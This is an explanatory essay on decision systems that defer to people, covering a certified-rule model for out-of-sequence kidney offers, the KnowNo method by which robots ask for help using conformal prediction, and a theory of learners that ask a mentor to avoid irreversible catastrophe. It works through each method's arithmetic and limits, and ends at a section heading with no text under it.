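When a kidney becomes available from a donor who has died, a matching system ranks the compatible patients by waiting time, medical factors and distance in a list called the match run. An organ procurement organisation, which handles the donation, offers the kidney down the list until a transplant centre accepts it for one of its patients. The kidney deteriorates during this process. A quarter of the kidneys that are eventually transplanted are first offered to at least 73 candidates, according to *Predicting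 offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* (2025). In 2024, 29.3% of the kidneys recovered for transplant from deceased donors were not transplanted, according to the annual report of the national registry, OPTN/SRTR.

If the organisation expects working through the list to take too long, it may offer the kidney out of sequence to a centre that seems likely to use it. This could save the kidney, but it passes over patients who were higher on the list.

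### Deriving the threshold

Pollack and colleagues call a kidney early-matchable if a centre accepts it within the first 100 places on the list. Let *p* be the chance of that. Keeping a kidney on the sequence is a mistake if nobody accepts it in time, and this mistake costs 1. Taking a kidney off the sequence is a mistake if the list would have placed it early, and this costs β. The main results use β = 0.5, so risking the loss of a kidney counts twice as much as bypassing the queue for no reason. The expected costs are:

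- staying on the sequence: 1 − *p*
- leaving the sequence: 0.5*p*

The expected loss from staying is no greater than from leaving when 1 − *p* ≤ 0.5*p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. For other values of β, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + β). The reasoning is the same as in Chow's rule, except that both options are actions and review has no assigned loss. Deferral is needed only because nobody knows *p* exactly.

### When a rule certifies an action

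The system, called the Arbitrator, uses two models with human-readable rules. One is a decision tree, which sorts every kidney into exactly one group, or leaf, by features of the donor. The other is a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, a model that averages many trees. The forest rules overlap, and some kidneys match none of them. A typical condition uses the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a score from 0% to 100% where lower is better, or the donor's creatinine, a blood measure that rises when the kidneys work badly.

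Pollack and colleagues learn the rules from one set of kidneys and use a second set to measure how often centres accepted the kidneys that match each rule. If *n* kidneys match and a share *q* of them found a centre early, the 99% Wilson interval for the rule's true rate is

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 2.576.

A rule certifies staying if the whole interval lies above 2/3, certifies leaving if it lies entirely below, and otherwise abstains. Suppose centres accepted 58 of 100 matching kidneys early. The interval runs from 45% to 70%, which includes 2/3, so the better action is still in doubt and the rule abstains. If they had accepted 232 of 400, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would run from 52% to 64%, and the rule would certify leaving.

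When a kidney matches several forest rules, the combined interval runs from their lowest lower bound to their highest upper bound. The forest therefore certifies an action only if every matching rule certifies it. Rules without any measured kidneys don't count. A kidney with no matching rule gets an interval from 0 to 1, so the forest always abstains.

The Arbitrator then combines the two models. It takes an action if both models certify it, or if one certifies it and the other abstains. If both abstain, or they certify opposite actions, it defers the kidney.

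### The test on 21,574 kidneys

The data cover 143,821 kidneys from 71,913 donors, from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025. Pollack and colleagues held out 15% of donors for testing, keeping each donor's kidneys together. In the table, a decision counts as accurate if it keeps an early-matchable kidney on the sequence or takes any other kidney off it. XGBoost is a larger tree-based model that is too complicated to read as rules.

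| Which models certified the action | Kidneys | Arbitrator accuracy | Arbitrator cost | XGBoost accuracy | XGBoost cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 17,121 (79.4%) | 84.9% | 0.114 | 85.3% | 0.108 |
| Decision tree only | 1,689 (7.8%) | 56.5% | 0.287 | 65.8% | 0.224 |
| Forest rules only | 1,371 (6.4%) | 60.6% | 0.267 | 65.3% | 0.222 |
| Neither, or opposite actions (deferred) | 1,393 (6.5%) | – | – | 70.4% | 0.202 |
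| All, with XGBoost deciding deferred cases | 21,574 | 80.2% | 0.143 | 81.5% | 0.131 |

The Arbitrator resolved 93.5% of the kidneys and deferred 6.5%. Its selective risk works out to about 19.1%, slightly worse than XGBoost's 18.5% error rate when deciding every case without a certificate. In return, the operator gets a written rule behind each decision, which a clinician can inspect and reject.

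Pollack and colleagues used XGBoost in place of a clinician for the deferred kidneys. XGBoost compared its own estimate of *p* with 2/3 without computing an interval, so the fallback was an uncertified threshold. Its 70.4% accuracy is no evidence of how well a person would decide.

Most of the difficult kidneys were of middling quality. Between 60% and 70% on the KDPI scale, the system deferred 16.0% of kidneys and relied on a single model for another 36.5%. Above 85%, both models certified the same action for 94.9% of kidneys. Pollack and colleagues also tried a stricter policy that acts only when both models certify. It lowered the average cost from 0.143 to 0.135, but deferred 20.6% of kidneys instead of 6.5%.

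### A cheaper action can be a poor prediction

Certified decisions by the tree alone were 56.5% accurate, while XGBoost was 70.4% accurate on the kidneys that nobody could certify, but these figures describe different kidneys. XGBoost was only 65.8% accurate on the tree-only group, so about five points of the gap reflect harder cases and about nine reflect the tree's decisions.

Unequal losses explain some of the rest. For a kidney with *p* = 0.58, the expected loss is 0.42 from staying on the sequence and 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29 from leaving it, so leaving is better. But the list would probably have placed the kidney early, so anyone who scores the decision to leave as a prediction will mark it wrong 58% of the time.

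One leaf of the tree fits this example closely. It covers kidneys with a KDPI between 78.5% and 90.5% that meet a few other conditions, and its interval runs from 49.9% to 66.3%. The whole interval is below 2/3, so the leaf certifies leaving, although the interval's midpoint is 58%. More data could narrow the interval and make the certificate firmer, but wouldn't make the outcome for any of these kidneys easier to predict.

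The forest-only group shows the same effect in the test results. The published error rates imply that the forest rules alone sent 627 kidneys off the sequence, of which 349 (56%) were early-matchable. At 0.5 for each of those 349 errors, the total penalty was 174.5. Keeping all 627 on the sequence would have given a penalty of 278, one for each kidney that was not early-matchable.

The tree-only group did worse than unequal costs can explain. By the same arithmetic, the tree sent 990 kidneys off the sequence, half of them early-matchable, and kept 699 on it. Of those 699, 465 (66.5%) were early-matchable. This is just below 2/3, so keeping them on the sequence gained nothing, although every leaf behind those decisions had an interval entirely above 2/3. Sending all 1,689 kidneys off the sequence would have cost 482.5, compared with 484 for the certified decisions. Chance may account for some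 of this, since a rate measured on 699 kidneys has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A more basic reason is that a leaf's interval describes all the kidneys in the leaf, while the tree-only group contains only those on which the forest abstained.

### What the 99% covers

A leaf's average can hide large differences between kidneys. Suppose a leaf contains 300 kidneys with a 90% chance of early acceptance and 200 with a 10% chance. The average is 58%, and the best single policy is to leave the sequence, with an expected loss of 0.29 per kidney. An operator who could tell the two kinds apart would keep the 300 on the sequence and take the other 200 off it, reducing the loss to 0.08. As with the guarantees for patient groups, the certificate holds for the group and not for each member. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge this, and their test contains 350 kidneys for which the tree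 and the forest certified opposite actions. Both certificates can be correct, because each concerns the average of a different group to which the kidney belongs.

The intervals also do not correct for the number of rules. At least 141 rules (63 leaves and 78 forest rules) received a certificate. A rule that belongs on the other side of the threshold has up to about a 0.5% chance of receiving the wrong certificate, so over 141 rules the union bound only limits the chance of at least one mistake to about 70%. Lowering that bound to 0.5% would require intervals about 50% wider. The leaf's interval of 49.9% to 66.3% would then widen to roughly 45% to 70%, and the leaf would lose its certificate.

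This matters less than it would for a limit on errors. The loss from choosing the wrong action is 1.5 times the distance between the true rate and the threshold of 2/3, and a rule that gets the wrong certificate by bad luck probably has a true rate close to that threshold. If its true rate were 70%, leaving would give a loss of 0.35 instead of 0.30.

A third problem is that the kidneys are not independent. Nearly every donor in the data contributed two, and for at least 77% of donors both kidneys have the same label. That implies a correlation of at least 0.5 across the whole dataset, though it should be lower within a rule, which accounts for some of what the two kidneys share. At a correlation of 0.5, a nominal 99% interval would contain the true rate only about 96% of the time. Pollack and colleagues suggest that large groups reduce the problem, but a larger group has the same proportion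 of pairs, so the shortfall in coverage stays the same.

The test also provides little evidence about future kidneys, because its kidneys come from the same years as the training data. Early acceptance fell from 71.8% of kidneys in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. The models account for this by using the year of recovery as a feature, so some certificates no longer apply to new kidneys. The leaf in the example above, for instance, covers only kidneys recovered up to 2019.

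### Past acceptance as a label

Even a perfect interval would describe what transplant centres did, which may differ from what they should have done. The records also leave some doubt about what the centres did, because they link an acceptance to a donor without identifying which kidney the centre took. If a donor has one early acceptance and surgeons transplanted both kidneys, Pollack and colleagues label both as early-matchable. They had to assign labels from a single early acceptance for 22.8% of donors.

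The 100-offer cut-off is a reasonable way to identify kidneys at risk of discard. Of the kidneys still unplaced at that point, 58% were eventually discarded, compared with 20% of those at the start of the list. But centres later accepted 1,465 of the 7,447 test kidneys that count as failures to match early, so the full cost of 1 is too high for some of these kidneys.

Pollack and colleagues also exclude every donor with a recorded out-of-sequence placement, which removes 16,056 kidneys, because they want to learn how kidneys fare on the standard list. But a system in use would have to handle these donors too. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, found that out-of-sequence placements made up 22.6% of deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2024. Organisations left the sequence at a median of place 29, long before place 100.

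The missing kidneys may not all have been hard to place. For half of the donors in that cohort, the other kidney was placed through the standard list, at a median position of 9. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (2026) also warns that out-of-sequence kidneys are not all of one kind. Excluding them could therefore bias the acceptance rates in either direction.

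It is probably incomplete as well. Some organisations record out-of-sequence placements under code 799, a general "other, specify" code. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules, includes 799 among the codes that identify these placements in *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* (2025) counted 430 transplants in 2023 whose free-text notes under such codes clearly described an out-of-sequence placement, 12% of the total. Pollack and colleagues do not use code 799 for their exclusions, so a kidney placed out of sequence under that code with a patient far down the list would look like one that the standard sequence had failed to place.

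The largest gap is that the cost formula assigns no cost to a hard-to-place kidney that leaves the sequence, as if leaving always rescued it. If leaving rescues only a share *s* of these kidneys, its cost is 0.5*p* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), and the threshold drops from 2/3 to *s* ÷ (*s* + 0.5). If half are rescued, the threshold is 0.5. The kidney with *p* = 0.58 should then stay, at a cost of 0.42 against 0.50 for leaving, but its certificate supports leaving, however narrow the interval.

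The study did not measure *s*. The Arbitrator flagged 1,920 (70.1%) of the 2,738 discarded test kidneys with a KDPI below 85%. Pollack and colleagues project from their results that about 3,700 of the kidneys unused in 2023 could have been candidates for faster placement. These figures count flagged kidneys, and it is unknown how many of them a faster route would have saved.

The US government doubts that out-of-sequence placement works at all. *Staying Compliant*, guidance from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees organ allocation, reports that non-use rose as out-of-sequence placement rose, and that organisations that place more organs out of sequence tend to have more unused organs. This can't settle whether the practice works, since a run of difficult kidneys would raise both figures, but it doesn't support the assumption that out-of-sequence placement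 is certain to rescue a kidney.

The harm of bypassing the queue, β, is a judgement. For a kidney with *p* = 0.58, leaving the queue no longer has the lower expected loss once β exceeds about 0.72. Using a single β also means treating every bypass alike, regardless of who gains from it. Yu and colleagues compared the recipients of two kidneys from the same donor, one allocated out of sequence and one not. The out-of-sequence recipients were more likely to have private insurance and a college degree, and had spent a median of 2.7 years on dialysis, against 4.7 years for the others (excluding people transplanted before they needed dialysis).

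A certificate also does not give an organisation permission to act. HRSA requires procurement organisations to follow the match run unless an approved variance applies, and states that no variance is approved for expedited placement. In April 2026, a working group told the OPTN board that it had drafted criteria for kidneys that may need faster placement, but parts of the wider reform were still in development or on hold (OPTN, 2026).

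### An exploratory audit of the rules

Because the rules are readable, a reviewer can compare them with medical research and look for habits that the models should not copy. Pollack and colleagues tried this with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6. After merging neighbouring leaves that certified the same action, they had 113 rules to check. The agent chose 18 research papers and two guidance or monitoring documents, then kept the certified action for 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and proposed the opposite action for eight. If its judgements were sound, 81.0% of all test kidneys would remain eligible for automation.

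All eight reversals would keep kidneys on the sequence when the rules would remove them. Six concern high creatinine, which can come from an acute injury that the kidney may recover from. The agent hardly discovered this independently, since the researchers had told it to prioritize such rules. They had also encouraged it to be permissive about keeping and reversing actions, and had set no criteria in advance for finding or grading studies. The agent gave individual reasons for the eight reversals and several of the referrals, and assigned the remaining rules by type. Pollack and colleagues call the audit exploratory and leave clinical validation to later work.

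One reversal concerns kidneys with a low KDPI and very high creatinine, from donors whose recorded cause of death was not lack of oxygen. Centres seldom accepted them early, and the interval runs from 15.8% to 53.4%. The agent cited studies in which kidneys with acute injury survived about as well as others after transplant. Those studies followed kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant, so they may not apply to kidneys that surgeons refused.

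Even if they do apply, keeping these kidneys on the sequence helps only if centres start accepting them. At the top of the interval, where *p* = 0.534, the loss is 0.47 for keeping a kidney on the sequence and 0.27 for taking it off. Past refusals may be a good forecast of how many offers the next kidney will need, even if they are a poor guide to which kidneys are worth transplanting.

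## Robots that ask for help when several actions remain plausible

The kidney system chose between two fixed actions, but a robot that follows spoken instructions may have many to choose from, and the instruction may not make clear which one the person wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A good model could infer that the metal bowl is unsafe, but if both bowls were plastic, only the person could say which one they meant. The paper's system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction to decide which actions are plausible and asks for help when more than one remains.

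### From instruction to question

KnowNo handles an instruction in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then proposes four different actions, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for an action not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's confidence score.
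3. Every option whose score reaches a cut-off goes into a set.
4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose from the set. If the right option isn't there, the person stops the robot.

Scoring whole sentences tends to give longer descriptions of the same action a lower probability. The multiple-choice format avoids this problem.

Suppose the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.25 to the metal one and less than 0.1 to each of the other options. With a cut-off of 0.2, the robot asks which bowl to use. With a cut-off of 0.3, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

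### Deriving the cut-off

Let ε be the share of new tasks in which the set may leave out the right action. (This is different from α, the limit on selective risk.) Suppose the operator allows 15% and has 99 calibration tasks, each labelled with the right action. The nonconformity score of a task is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely. The operator then:

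1. computes the 99 scores and sorts them from smallest to largest;
2. multiplies 99 + 1 by 0.85, which gives 85 (in general, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up);
3. takes the 85th smallest score, *q*;
4. includes an action in a new task's set if its probability is at least 1 − *q*.

If the 85th smallest score is 0.8, for example, the cut-off is 0.2.

To see why this works, suppose we also score the new task's right action, which makes 100 scores. The set includes that action exactly when its score is no larger than *q*, which, ignoring ties, means the score is among the 85 smallest of the 100. If the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, the chance of this is 85%. Ties can only raise that chance.

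The ranks are equally likely if the 100 tasks are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same tasks is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are tasks drawn at random from a fixed list without repeats, even though those draws aren't independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe exchangeability as the fundamental property that the method requires. The tasks would not be exchangeable if a robot were calibrated in one home and used in another where people give vaguer instructions.

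The argument holds even for a poor model, which gives low probabilities to right actions and so lowers the cut-off and produces larger sets. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, with an 85% target, the sets included a right action 87% of the time with both Google's PaLM-2L and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E whatever the question, and the robot would have asked for help on 86% of tasks with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

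The 85% guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets. With 99 tasks, about one calibration set in ten gives a cut-off that includes the right action less than roughly 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 calibration tasks and a stricter cut-off, chosen so that the probability δ of getting a calibration set that misses the target is at most 1%. For a 15% error limit, their formula selects the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. This leaves 43 calibration tasks beyond the cut-off, which is also the largest number of errors in 400 that would pass a binomial test for the 15% limit at that δ. Labelling 400 tasks took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

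### How much help the robot needed

The main baseline, Simple Set, treats the same confidence scores as accurate probabilities. It adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes the chosen level. Ensemble Set does the same, but takes each option's probability to be the share of 20 differently prompted runs that chose it. Of the other three baselines, one prompts the model to write out the set itself, one prompts it to state whether it is certain, and one never asks for help.

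In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. Over 200 trials for each kind of vagueness, KnowNo stayed closest overall to its 85% target. At some success levels it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set, and its advantage grew as the instructions became more ambiguous. Ensemble Set also did well at some levels, but it took 20 times as much computation and stopped improving when none of its 20 runs chose the right option.

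The researchers then tested two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a 75% target and 50 trials per method. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with an 85% target.

| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of tasks |
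| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced help by 10–24% overall. In the physical tests, the reduction was 14 percentage points for food-sorting steps and for kitchen tasks, but only 8 points for whole food-sorting tasks. To make the comparison fair, they first tuned Simple Set in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans. Left at its nominal 75% level, Simple Set would have asked for help on 87% of food-sorting steps.

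The kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out the right action. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and it assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly.

### Errors when the robot acts alone

An inclusion guarantee limits how often the robot's set of plausible actions leaves out the right one across all tasks, whereas selective risk is the error rate on only the tasks the robot handles alone. Suppose the robot faces 1,000 tasks, acts alone on 200 and asks about 800. If the guarantee allows a 15% miss rate, the set can leave out the right action on 150 tasks. If all 150 are among the 200 the robot handles alone, it is wrong on 75% of them, yet the guarantee still holds. If they are all among the 800 instead, the robot makes no mistakes when acting alone, but the person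 has to stop it 150 times.

Sets with only one action plausibly miss the right action more often than the nominal rate, because a set with three options has more chances to include it. An overconfident model makes this worse by giving nearly all the probability to one wrong action. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery dataset where the sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the compounds whose set contained only the label "active" were not active.

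The published figures don't show how often the kitchen robot was wrong when it acted alone. It did so on 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 39%. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives KnowNo's planner examples of earlier reasoning and measures this rate directly. Its "overstep rate" is the share of wrong choices among those where the planner was certain, which is the planner's selective risk. The paper also counts irrelevant questions, such as a robot offering an apple to someone who asked for a soda. KnowNo's guarantee treats a set of options that includes the apple as a success if it also contains the right drink.

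To bound the robot's error rate when it acts alone, the operator needs a second calibration. The operator fixes the cut-off, runs the planner on fresh labelled tasks, keeps those where the set has one option, and applies the binomial test to them. If the robot acts alone on 20% of tasks, 300 fresh tasks yield about 60 for the test. With 60, the test certifies a 15% error limit at δ = 5% if the robot makes at most four errors. Reusing the first calibration set would require a correction, because those tasks helped to choose the cut-off.

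Another method, from Jin and Ren, is also conformal but changes the comparison group. When a new task gets a single-option set, the method finds the calibration tasks that would also have received single-option sets in its place, and computes a new cut-off from those alone. Among new tasks selected for having single-option sets, the recomputed sets include the right answer at the guaranteed rate. However, a recomputed set may contain several options, so the robot may still have to ask. If the robot acts only when the recomputed set also has one option, this is a further selection, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the tasks that remain.

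### Several steps and imperfect help

If each step's set is allowed a 15% chance of leaving out the right action, the chance that at least one set does so in a three-step task could reach 45%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also notes that exchangeability is less plausible when decisions follow one another, since each action changes what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating the whole task as one calibration case and scoring it by its worst step. If the model gave the right actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the nonconformity score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The operator finds *q* as before and uses the same cut-off at every step of a new task. The sets include the right action at every step exactly when the lowest probability the model gives to a right action in that task reaches the cut-off, so the 85% now applies to whole tasks.

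The calibration sequences assume that the robot did the right thing at each earlier step. In use, this holds until a set first leaves out the right action, and by then the task already counts as a failure under the guarantee. This approach lowers the cut-off and leads to more questions, which helps explain why the food-sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of its tasks.

The proof also assumes that the person chooses correctly whenever the right action is in the set. If the robot asks about 80% of single-step tasks and the person answers 5% of those questions wrongly, the failure rate could rise by 4 points, from 15% to 19%. An operator who knew the person's error rate could compensate by calibrating at 11%.

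When several actions are acceptable in a task with several steps, the guarantee holds only if the person chooses the acceptable action that the model ranked highest, because the calibration sequences followed that action. Ren and colleagues present the options in ranked order and ask for the first acceptable one. The guarantee does not cover choosing the second acceptable option, even though that would be a sensible answer.

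### Successors that reduce the number of questions

The number of options grows quickly with the size of a robot team. Five robots with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint actions. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), the robots choose in turn, each with its own set of plausible actions, while keeping a guarantee for the whole mission. The separate sets also let the person see which robot needs help.

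Another approach is to train the model to produce smaller sets. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) add a penalty during training when a set contains the right action along with others. The penalty doesn't apply when the right action is missing, so the model learns to include the right action before it learns to narrow the set. They trained Gemma3-1B, a small open model, to move objects around a simulated grid, and calibrated it for a 95% target.

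With ordinary training, the planner asked for help on 12.7% of steps. The new method reduced this to 9.7% and raised the share of missions completed without questions from 41.2% to 49.8%. Both versions succeeded on 98.7% of missions, well above the target, probably because a mission can often succeed by a route other than the labelled one.

These figures also put an upper bound on how often the robot failed without asking for help. Even if every failure occurred in a mission without questions, only about 2.6% of those missions would have failed. The 95% guarantee alone would have allowed about 10% of them to fail.

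The planner also succeeded on 98.1% of 80 missions in a smaller grid with different objects, although its calibration tasks came from the original grid and the guarantee doesn't cover that change. It asked for help less often in the smaller grid, on 6% of steps, which suggests that the new missions were easier. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work in a harder environment.

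### When the robot cannot carry out the plan

KnowNo assumes that the arm can carry out the chosen action. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) remove that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator, and describes the outcomes in words. A second model compares the descriptions with the instruction and can also choose "none of the above". If the conformal set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to guide the arm and later trains on the correction.

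These two kinds of help take very different amounts of effort, and the system used the more demanding kind sparingly. When placing a cup in a bin, it needed help on 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will and 16% when disagreement between several copies of the controller triggered the request. Asking for clarification raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, which is only three more successes in 20 trials. The guarantee depends on the simulator and the written descriptions being accurate.

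In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) certify the outcome of the whole task instead of using sets. Their system, R2-VLA, works with models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. At each step, it estimates how far the model's movement would be from an expert's, and hands the step to the expert if the estimate is above a threshold. The operator runs complete calibration tasks at each candidate threshold, counts the failed tasks, and applies the binomial test with a Bonferroni correction. The system then uses the passing threshold that requires the least help.

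The expert takes part in these runs, so its mistakes count as failures too. The certificate therefore allows for imperfect help, but it holds only if equally good help is available in use. In the tests, the expert was another trained controller, so a certificate for human helpers would need calibration runs with people. R2-VLA also adds the expert's corrections to its memory, which changes its behaviour, so Liu and colleagues recertify the threshold on fresh tasks after each update.

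In simulation, R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type. The exception reached 78.9% against a target of 80%, a gap that could be due to chance. For the model π0-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% with the expert handling 49% of steps. When the expert handled the same share of steps chosen at random, success was only 65.5%, so using the threshold to decide when to ask improved the results. But the certificate limits the failures of the robot and expert together. On long tasks, π0-FAST met a 40% success target while the expert handled two thirds of the steps, so this result is no evidence that the robot could be trusted alone.

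In *Calibrating World Action Models*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) train a robot's controller to estimate its own chance of success instead of using a certificate. When the estimate falls below a chosen level, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra takes over until the estimate recovers. With a 30% budget for agent calls, these takeovers prevented 57.6% of one controller's failures in simulation, compared with 16.3% for calls at random times. Training on the agent's successful takeovers then raised the success rates of the controllers working alone by 13.1% to 24.7%.

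## A learner that asks a mentor until it can act alone

An operator may tolerate a 15% failure rate from a robot that fetches drinks, because the robot can go back for the right one, but some mistakes can't be undone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a series of situations, some dangerous, and can ask a mentor what to do. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, such as a serious medical error or a vehicle crash. The mentor is the fallback, such as a doctor who supervises an automated doctor or a driver who can take the wheel. The aim is for the agent to need the mentor less over time, without causing a catastrophe while it learns.

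### Why a small error rate is not enough

Any fixed risk of catastrophe per step, if above zero, leads to catastrophe eventually. If the risk is 0.1% per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000. A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps requires a risk of about 0.001% per step, and the same chance of surviving a million steps requires a risk a thousand times smaller.

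A falling error rate may not be enough when any mistake might be fatal. The usual goal in online learning theory, where a system learns from cases as it handles them, is an average error that approaches zero. A learner could meet this goal while making 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million. Its average error falls from 1% to 0.1%, but its total number of mistakes grows tenfold.

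Plaut and colleagues therefore limit the total risk. The agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own, so if the mentor's chance is 99.9% and the agent's is 99%, the regret is 0.9 percentage points. As the planned number of steps *T* grows, the regret must approach zero, and so must the share of steps on which the agent asks, which means coverage approaches 100%.

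The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. With zero regret, it is as safe as the mentor but no safer.

### Why limited asking fails in general

The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answer to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by *n* numbers, which defines a distance between any two situations. They assume "local generalization", meaning that using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between them, where *L* is a constant. If *L* is 1 and the distance is 0.01, the added risk is at most one percentage point.

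Even under this assumption, they prove that an agent whose share of questions approaches zero can have a regret that approaches 1. The mentor is then perfectly safe, while the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof constructs a problem in which this happens:

1. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into many equal sections.
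2. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is safe. The other action is slightly risky, most of all in the middle of the section and not at all at its edges. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without breaking the distance rule.
3. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and about half of its guesses are wrong.
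4. There must also be far fewer sections than steps. A wrong action is less risky in a narrow section, and with *T* sections and *L* = 1, even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least about 61% of the time.

With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, the agent never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions there. Each adds an average risk of only 0.0025%, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

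The result holds even if the agent knows *L* and the full list of situations in advance. It is a worst-case result, though, and the mentor in the proof follows a policy with no pattern to learn.

### When a limited number of questions is enough

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give two versions of this assumption. They start with the case of two possible actions and then extend the result to more than two.

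One version requires the policy class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. For example, the class of policies that brake if an obstacle is closer than some cut-off has VC dimension 1. For any single obstacle, some policies in the class brake and others don't, but for two obstacles at different distances, no policy brakes only for the farther one. This version also requires situations to be spread out enough that no region has more than a fixed multiple of the probability it would have if all situations were equally likely.

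The other version drops that requirement and lets an opponent choose every situation, but it needs a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is roughly the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The braking policies don't meet this condition if distance is continuous, because the opponent can always pick another distance between the ones the learner already knows.

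The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives each one the same weight. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor whatever the situation, and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and takes that policy's action as its proposal.
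3. It searches its stored answers for the nearest situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that situation is too far away, or none exists, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
4. If the situation is close enough, it carries out the proposed action.

The random questions limit how many times the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm from each mistake. As *T* grows, the algorithm uses a smaller distance. The number of mistakes grows roughly like *T* to the power 1/(2*n* + 1), but the added risk of each one shrinks like *T* to the power −2/(2*n* + 1), so the total added risk falls. The table shows these rates for *n* = 1 and *L* = 1. It leaves out the constants and logarithms in the actual bounds, so its values show only the trend.

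| Planned steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Each row has a lower total risk than the one before because the operator plans for a longer run and sets a stricter distance from the start; the total doesn't fall during a run.

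The agent has to ask much more often when situations are described in more detail. If each description has ten numbers instead of one, then by the same formula the agent asks on 72% of a million steps, and reaching 10% would take 10⁴² steps. This is because the agent has to ask about every region of a ten-dimensional space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension.

An assumption like local generalization is also essential. Without one, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread situations.

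### Agents that seek reward and change their surroundings

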